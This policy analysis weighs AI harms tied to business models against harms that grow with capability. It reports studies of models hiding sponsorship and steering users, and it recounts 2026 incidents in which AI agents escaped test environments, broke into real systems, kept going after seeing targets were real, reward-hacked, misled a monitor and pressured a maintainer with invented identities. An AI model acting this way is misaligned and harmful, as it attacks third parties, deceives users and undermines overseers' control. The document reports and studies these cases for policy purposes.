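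Eighteen of the 23 models tested recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, compared with 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to users who seemed well off 64% of the time and to users who seemed poor 49% of the time. GPT-5.1 did not tell users that a recommendation was sponsored in 89% of trials, and Claude 4.5 Opus did not in 98%. In another scenario, GPT-5.1 recommended loans from a sponsor that was a predatory lender 71% of the time.

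A sentence in the instructions was enough to make these models sell flights, though nobody had trained them to do so. A deployer with no access to the training could therefore cause the harm by itself. The differences between the models also suggest that developers can make a model more resistant. Users have some defence too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models and added a short request from the user. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. However, only users who already suspect the advice will make the request.

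These tests used simulated customers, but Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,012 real people, which *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises. A chatbot that actively promoted sponsored electronic books got many more people to choose them than the usual sponsored placement in search results did. When people could keep the book or take a dollar instead, the researchers found no significant sign that those the chatbot persuaded valued their books less, so it is less clear whether the chatbot left people with worse purchases.

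This matters most for ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) cites 2025 data in which about 2% of ChatGPT conversations asked for product or service recommendations. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. But on 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to logged-in American adults on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. Its more expensive plans have no advertisements. Within six weeks, advertising was reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year. By 11 August OpenAI had also launched advertisements in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and it planned to add more countries during the year.

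OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisements do not influence answers and appear in a labelled space apart from them. OpenAI chooses each advertisement by matching advertisers to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to advertisements. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and cannot read conversations. OpenAI says that it shows no advertisements to users who are, or seem to be, under 18, and keeps them away from subjects such as health and politics. Free users can switch advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day.

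Wu and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their models had instructions to favour sponsors and OpenAI says that it keeps advertising out of its answers. The result shows what most models would do if a company dropped that policy. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects that users cannot check OpenAI's promise without access to the training. An auditor could check part of it by putting the same questions to accounts with and without advertising, though the plans may also differ in other ways, such as which model answers. Putting adverts in a labelled box still leaves the company with an incentive to prolong conversations.

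### How much depends on the business model

Payment is clearly part of the cause of harm from sponsored recommendations. If no airline paid a commission, the company would have no reason to favour the more expensive flight. A rule against paid influence over answers would address this cause directly.

The case is weaker for manipulation and flattery. Replika had no advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues tested it, but it still tried to stop 31% of departing users from leaving. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that usage fees and retention targets reward continued conversation even when the user would be better off stopping. Under a flat subscription, heavy users need more computing but pay nothing extra, which weakens this incentive without removing it.

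Ordinary post-training can produce sycophancy without any of these incentives. The paid raters who compare replies judge a single exchange, and Anderson and colleagues argue that they will tend to reward agreement. ChatGPT's withdrawn update fits this account, since OpenAI launched it more than nine months before the product carried any advertising. According to Williams and colleagues, a model in training usually has no information about the paid rater, so it can learn only to please people in general, but when the ratings come from users themselves, it can learn which of them are easiest to exploit.

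As with the invented assistant, the evidence linking rewards to behaviour is much stronger than the evidence linking revenue to rewards. It supports limits on what companies train their models to maximise, particularly when the training signal comes from users, more firmly than it supports a general preference for subscriptions over advertising.

Rules against sycophancy also need a way to measure it, and some existing measures are doubtful. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) examined four common indicators, which count features such as validation, positive tone and indirect wording. They used replies to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel, in cases where the most popular answer was that they were. Replies that scored as more sycophantic also tended to be more receptive, meaning they acknowledged the other person's view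 while disagreeing with it (correlation 0.64). When a language model rewrote human replies to be more receptive, it kept the original verdict 98% of the time, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions that reached the same verdict. On a seven-point scale, they rated the receptive versions 1.5 points higher when humans had written the original replies, but only 0.13 points higher when models had. The participants were judging other people's quarrels, so the experiment does not show that receptive advice leads to better decisions. But a regulator who relied on these indicators could penalise a chatbot for tactfully telling people that they are wrong.

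Isley and colleagues do not dispute that a model should keep its own judgement, which other tests measure more directly. For example, a tester can show a model the same poem twice, once from a user who loves it and once from a user who hates it, and see whether the model's opinion changes.

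## Political and commercial persuasion by AI

Unlike sycophancy, in which a chatbot adopts its user's opinion, persuasion changes that opinion. Both sides of the debate over whether to regulate AI capabilities or business models cite it as evidence. People who worry about advanced models consider persuasion a dangerous capability, because a system that argues better than experts could sway elections or win over the staff who oversee it. People who worry about commercial incentives answer that a model persuades nobody until someone with a candidate or product to promote tells it to. Researchers can partly test these claims by changing the model, its training and its instructions one at a time.

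### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test of political persuasion by AI. Its three experiments covered 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. Conversations shifted opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation. GPT-4o shifted opinion 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word written message.

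The table shows what happened when they changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) | Change in the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | +1.59 | Up where post-training was identical, erratic among commercial models |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
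| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of its August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Personal information about the user | +0.43 | Not reported |

For the result in the second row, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one that the fine-tuned GPT-4o scored highest. This increased the shift produced by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across all their tests, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

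Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude that post-training affects a model's persuasiveness more than scale does, which is true of future gains at the frontier. Training a model with ten times the compute of the largest current models would add less persuasiveness than OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did. But the models in the study spanned more than four orders of magnitude in compute, so by the study's estimate the largest should be over 6 points more persuasive than the smallest.

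Personal information made the model only slightly more persuasive, whether it came from the model's instructions or its training. This is surprising because much of the public worry about AI persuasion is about messages tailored to each voter.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an average shift of 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points produced by simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, and the number of such claims, or information density, explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The correlation between density and persuasion across instructions was 0.76, but the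 margin of error ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

### The cost in accuracy

The researchers also had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models had made. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample (correlation 0.84). It judged 81% of the claims more accurate than not, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that figure. The March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

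Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, which employs several of the researchers, suggests that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. A campaign that chose whatever persuades best could therefore spread more inaccurate claims without wanting to deceive anyone.

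### Newer models against experts and advertisements

Earlier work, including GPT-4 debates that Salvi and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, suggested that AI could match online workers at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against stronger opponents. Ordinary online workers shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models shifted it by about 12.9. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but still lost to the AI.

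The AI lost its lead and only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12.

In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers were typing to strangers, though, and may be more persuasive in other settings.

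*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots running on seven models with political advertisements, using 19,145 participants. Chatbots increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted at most a minute, while the conversations typically ran to seven exchanges, so some of the difference may come from the extra time participants spent with the chatbots.

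Chen and colleagues found that telling models to use facts did not make them more persuasive overall. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of four models when simply told to persuade, and the least persuasive when told to argue from information. By contrast, a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, which tested 12 models across three elections, found that facts did help. That study measured the effect by forbidding models to use facts, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the ban made the models worse in general. Information density is therefore a well-supported explanation of the British results, but it may not hold for every model and issue.

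Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same British researchers, found that how much a conversation changed people's attitudes did not predict how much it changed their behaviour. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue worked best for changing attitudes but had no such advantage for getting people to act.

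### Persuasion on behalf of a sponsor

Experiments with sponsored e-books are the clearest test of how instructions affect AI persuasion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, randomly designated a fifth of a catalogue of 5,495 books as sponsored and asked frequent readers to choose one from the full catalogue. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

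| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

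The same five models powered all four chatbot versions, so the increase from 26.8% to 61.2% came from the instructions. The models did not differ significantly from one another, which suggests that any company with a current model could achieve a similar increase once it had a sponsor.

Labels reduced the share of sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues' analysis of the conversations points to a possible reason. The tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, which a label on the sponsored book does not address. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, auditing the instructions that companies give their chatbots, or restricting particular persuasive techniques.

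The stakes in this experiment were low, since readers chose one cheap book in one session. Among those whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, learning which books were sponsored reduced the share who preferred their book to a dollar by only about 5 percentage points.

### What paid volunteers cannot show

Researchers paid the participants in all these studies. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their basic fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. However, they had already signed up for a study, while a voter can ignore an unexpected message from a campaign's chatbot.

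If a campaign messaged a million voters and 2% of them (an invented figure) stayed for a full conversation, a 12.9-point shift among those 20,000 people would average about a quarter of a point across the million. An ordinary advertisement persuades each viewer less but can reach far more people.

The effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on new donations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants.

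The timing and number of conversations probably matter more than the effect of any single one. The effect of a conversation the night before a vote has little time to fade, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The companies that run those chatbots have an advantage over any campaign because they don't have to persuade anyone to start a conversation.

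### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns have quickly taken up AI-generated ads, which differ from the chatbots in the experiments. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting such ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, according to a Poynter count cited in Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Nieman Lab, 2026). The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks these ads, had identified less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026). The 2026 spending was under 2% of the $11.6 billion in advertising that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for the whole cycle, as TV Technology's *Study* reports.

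Deck writes that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) instead reports that more than 90% of the spending supported Republicans. NHPR's account fits better with the project's October count, in which Republicans had sponsored 81% of the advertisements.

The $187 million figure is probably too low. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its researchers looked for news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI, so they would miss a well-made advertisement without a disclaimer. In October, only 27% of the advertisements they had found carried a disclaimer.

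None of this measures persuasion. The total shows what campaigns paid to run advertisements, including some in which AI made only part of the video, and many of those campaigns would have bought advertising anyway. Nobody randomly assigned voters to see the advertisements. Many of the Republicans they supported lost, and strategists who spoke to NHPR doubted that they had swayed voters, but a losing candidate might have lost by more without them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that such advertisements can backfire. The total covers only one-way videos. It leaves out the text conversations that some campaigns now reportedly hold with voters using AI, which are much closer to what the experiments tested.

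Existing laws mostly deal with deception. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, but not all of them require a disclaimer. PolitiFact reported that a group's AI-made advertisements had drawn about 1.4 million Facebook impressions by late June. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so its law did not apply to these advertisements.

### Which rules would reach a persuasive system

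A trigger based on training compute would miss much of this persuasion. Llama-3.1-8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. GPT-4o, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, also falls below the threshold, although its March 2025 version was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which both exceed it.

The small model's gain in persuasiveness came from having GPT-4o choose among its replies. Fine-tuning the open models on successful conversations added almost nothing, although Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, present the result as showing that very small models can be fine-tuned to match massive ones. The researchers had trained GPT-4o to choose replies through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could refuse such a job. An open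 model might choose just as well, but the experiments did not test that.

A rule triggered by measured persuasiveness could cover such a system if the test included everything that chooses the replies. The regulator would have to repeat the test after updates, since the two versions of GPT-4o had the same name and about the same compute. It would also have to test several kinds of instructions, because GPT-5 could rank first or last depending on them, and measure actions as well as opinions. Even then, the rule would be hard to enforce against someone running a modified open model in private.

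A rule on paid influence would cover the campaign or sponsor that orders the persuasion, whichever model it used. American political groups already report advertising spending to the Federal Election Commission, so regulators could build on that system. The rule could require campaigns to disclose their use of persuasive chatbots and make them responsible for the accuracy of what the chatbots claim. Accuracy matters because participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had lied was 0.05. A complete ban would be harder to justify, since persuasion is a normal part of politics and the same ability to persuade raised money for a children's charity.

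Covert foreign operations would not report their spending, and some influence involves no payment at all. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that if rival campaigns all rely on the same few models, the companies that supply those models could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A law covering that case would have to place a duty on the developer.

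## Harms that grow with model capability

A harm grows with capability when stronger models can cause it but weaker ones cannot, and the way the developer sells the model makes little difference. Breaking into computer networks depends much more on the model itself than political persuasion does. A small model could match a much larger one at political persuasion once a second model picked its replies, so size was a poor guide to that harm.

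Such harms can appear abruptly even if models improve gradually. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a model must get each one right on the first try. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step, that rises to 19%, and at 99% to 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a modest gain in skill can turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

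### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI measures hacking skill on simulated networks that a model must take over by itself. The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route of 32 steps. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the network in the December 2026 test, has stronger defences and no planted route. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results for the first two, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports those for Zero Energy.

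| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| By May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
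| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The test favoured the models in other ways besides the missing human defenders, disabled safeguards and accidental head start. Help Net Security reports that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly inside the simulation, and that the software had only the security updates available before September 2026. The network had no cloud services or real users, and the models had to obtain only one administrator's credentials. However, they had no internet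 access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same network, is better evidence of a link between capability and harm than the success rate alone.

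Other tests found a more gradual rise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. Irregular tests models for OpenAI.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI held the models' running budget fixed for that estimate, and a larger budget would raise their scores.

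OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking on its own scale, set out in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defines the next level, "Critical", to include models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August 2026 the company said that its Astra models might reach that level.

A model's skill seems to depend little on how it is sold. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run the models. The two performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

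How a model is distributed still affects how much harm its hacking skill does. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse and can watch for suspicious accounts. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer cannot watch what people do with weights they have downloaded. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026) reports AISI's forecast that open-weight models may have comparable hacking skill in 2027.

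Attacks on real organisations are harder to interpret. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack disabled some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days, but a hack can be called AI-powered even when AI did only a small part of the work.

### When models under test reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release. The models were taking a hacking test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. When they got stuck, they looked for answers on other companies' systems.

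Agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another and divided up the work. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and some refused to take part. Most of the others already had the answer they needed, but they continued for days because they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it. The break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several warnings before it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's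 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The public account of the earlier weeks therefore depends mainly on OpenAI.

Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. In each case the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into another company but stopped when it realised the target was real.

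Anthropic at first called these events closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends, but it later changed its view. In a second assessment, Anthropic (2026) replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and changed the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

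The AISI incident of 28 July, in which agents acted against real people in 10 of 122 runs, involved deliberate deception. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had not said how the agents could use it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed.

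### Biological misuse and loss of control

There is less direct evidence on biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The developers were not responding to a known attack.

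Tests of this kind mostly measure whether a model can supply knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object in *AI safety is not a model property* that much of this knowledge is already on the internet. Someone making a biological weapon would also have to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or getting infected, and spread the result. Help with knowledge matters most if a lack of knowledge is what stops people, and a test that compares a chatbot with a search engine cannot show whether it is.

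Developers can also try to keep a capability out of a model by removing dangerous material from its training data. AISI assessed this in October 2026 on open-weight protein models. The filtering was effective and largely preserved the models' other abilities, but someone who has the weights may be able to undo it with further training.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The term sometimes also covers a slow loss of human influence, which is a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control in the first sense, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

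METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined a smaller version of the danger, a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down, though it expected them to become harder to shut down within months. The companies could leave the exercise without an announcement, and METR admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its findings. In July, OpenAI's agents acted outside their test for days without the company's knowledge, which came close to what METR had described, but OpenAI was still able to stop them.

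More capable models do not always behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In its safety report (system card) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI likewise says the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be true because the tests put the model in different situations. A regulator would need to know how a model tends to behave as well as what it is capable of.

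Developers can miss such tendencies before release. Anthropic says its pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. The earlier Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only when staff were using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

### Is safety a property of the model?

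Narayanan and Kapoor think that testing a model by itself can rarely show whether it is safe. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page, and a model can write the email without access to the page. The only way to keep the model from helping criminals do this would be to make it refuse to write emails. They would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters, and use tests of models as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also think policymakers chose the threshold of 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily".

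Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test more than 100-fold. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline, as intended. A careful human stopped the worst of AISI's cases.

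But the phishing argument depends on the model having information about only a fragment of the crime. An agent that carries out a whole attack has information about the target, the obstacles and the results. That information may still not show whether the attack is authorised, since a hired security tester and a criminal can do exactly the same things to a network. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

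AISI's July runs also allow a rough comparison of models in the same setting. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused things that earlier ones had left online, but the setting alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well.

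OpenAI attributes much of what happened in July to reward hacking. Its review found that complex attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. Customers did not choose the rewards, and they may not even notice the problem, since Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded one of Anthropic's own monitors that the model's environment was simulated. They can reduce the damage by limiting what an agent has access to, but only the developer can retrain a hosted model to stop it cheating.

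In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. Another of their essays, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Slow adoption gives society time to prepare for harms that come from ordinary businesses using AI. It helps less against attackers, who can adopt a tool as soon as they get hold of it, while their victims may take years to improve their defences. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and concedes that none of its advice is new. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in had no customers.

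Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that taking over a simulated network still falls short of committing a real crime. An attacker would also have to get past the developer's safeguards, gain initial access to the network, and avoid or outpace a security team. Those barriers are outside the model, as their argument would predict. Any estimate of how long they will last is a forecast, and AISI's last forecast of that kind was wrong within the year.

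### Competition between developers

A company that sells advertising may gain from long conversations, but OpenAI gained nothing when its models broke into Hugging Face. The suspected commercial pressure here is rivalry, which may lead developers to train and release models before they know how to make them safe.

The companies' own policies provide some evidence that competition can weaken voluntary safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

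Even so, a company can slow down alone, at least for a while. OpenAI paused some training after the July incident, and on 26 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, was still on hold. OpenAI described the cost and the delay to its research as significant. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". If a company lost nothing by slowing down alone, it would have less need for its rivals to slow down too, so Anthropic's position is indirect evidence of competitive pressure.

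Any claim that competition caused the incidents of 2026 is an inference. OpenAI admits that it did not run its monitors on the test and that it handled early warnings badly. Haste could explain both failures, but so could ordinary misjudgement. AISI has no model to sell, yet it also left internet access open, had no monitoring designed for the test and was slow to revisit an old judgement about the risk. An accident of this kind can therefore happen at an organisation with no commercial rivals, although rivalry may have made accidents at the companies more likely. Rivalry also helped to produce the models that AISI was testing.

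The link between business models and harm may be closer in training. Customers pay for agents that finish difficult jobs, which gives developers a reason to reward persistence, and OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the July break-in. As with engagement, it is an inference that revenue influences what developers reward.

Competition can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer has little incentive to build the strongest possible attack with its own model, because it might then have to admit to knowingly releasing a tool for criminals.

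None of this depends much on how a company charges its customers. Two developers funded by subscriptions can race each other as hard as two funded by advertising. A rule that made only some developers slow down would leave them exposed to competition from the rest, including the makers of open-weight models a few months behind.

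## Weighing present harms against possible catastrophes

The hypothetical assistant harms thousands of people every year, while no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. A legislature with time for only one bill needs a way to compare an ongoing harm with a disaster that may never happen. The usual tool is expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives an example. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, and each mistake costs an average of $500,000 in legal claims, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

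### A ranking that depends on a guess

The figures in this comparison are also invented. The assistant's engagement reward harms 15,000 people a year. Suppose each loses a tenth of a year of healthy life, so a rule against the reward (the "reward rule") would save 1,500 healthy years annually. Suppose also that thieves might steal a powerful model and use it to cause a disaster that kills a million people, who each lose 40 healthy years, for a total of 40 million. A rule that makes developers guard their models better (the "security rule") would halve the chance of this disaster.

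| Chance of the disaster each year | Expected loss per year (healthy years) | Saved by the security rule | Saved by the reward rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
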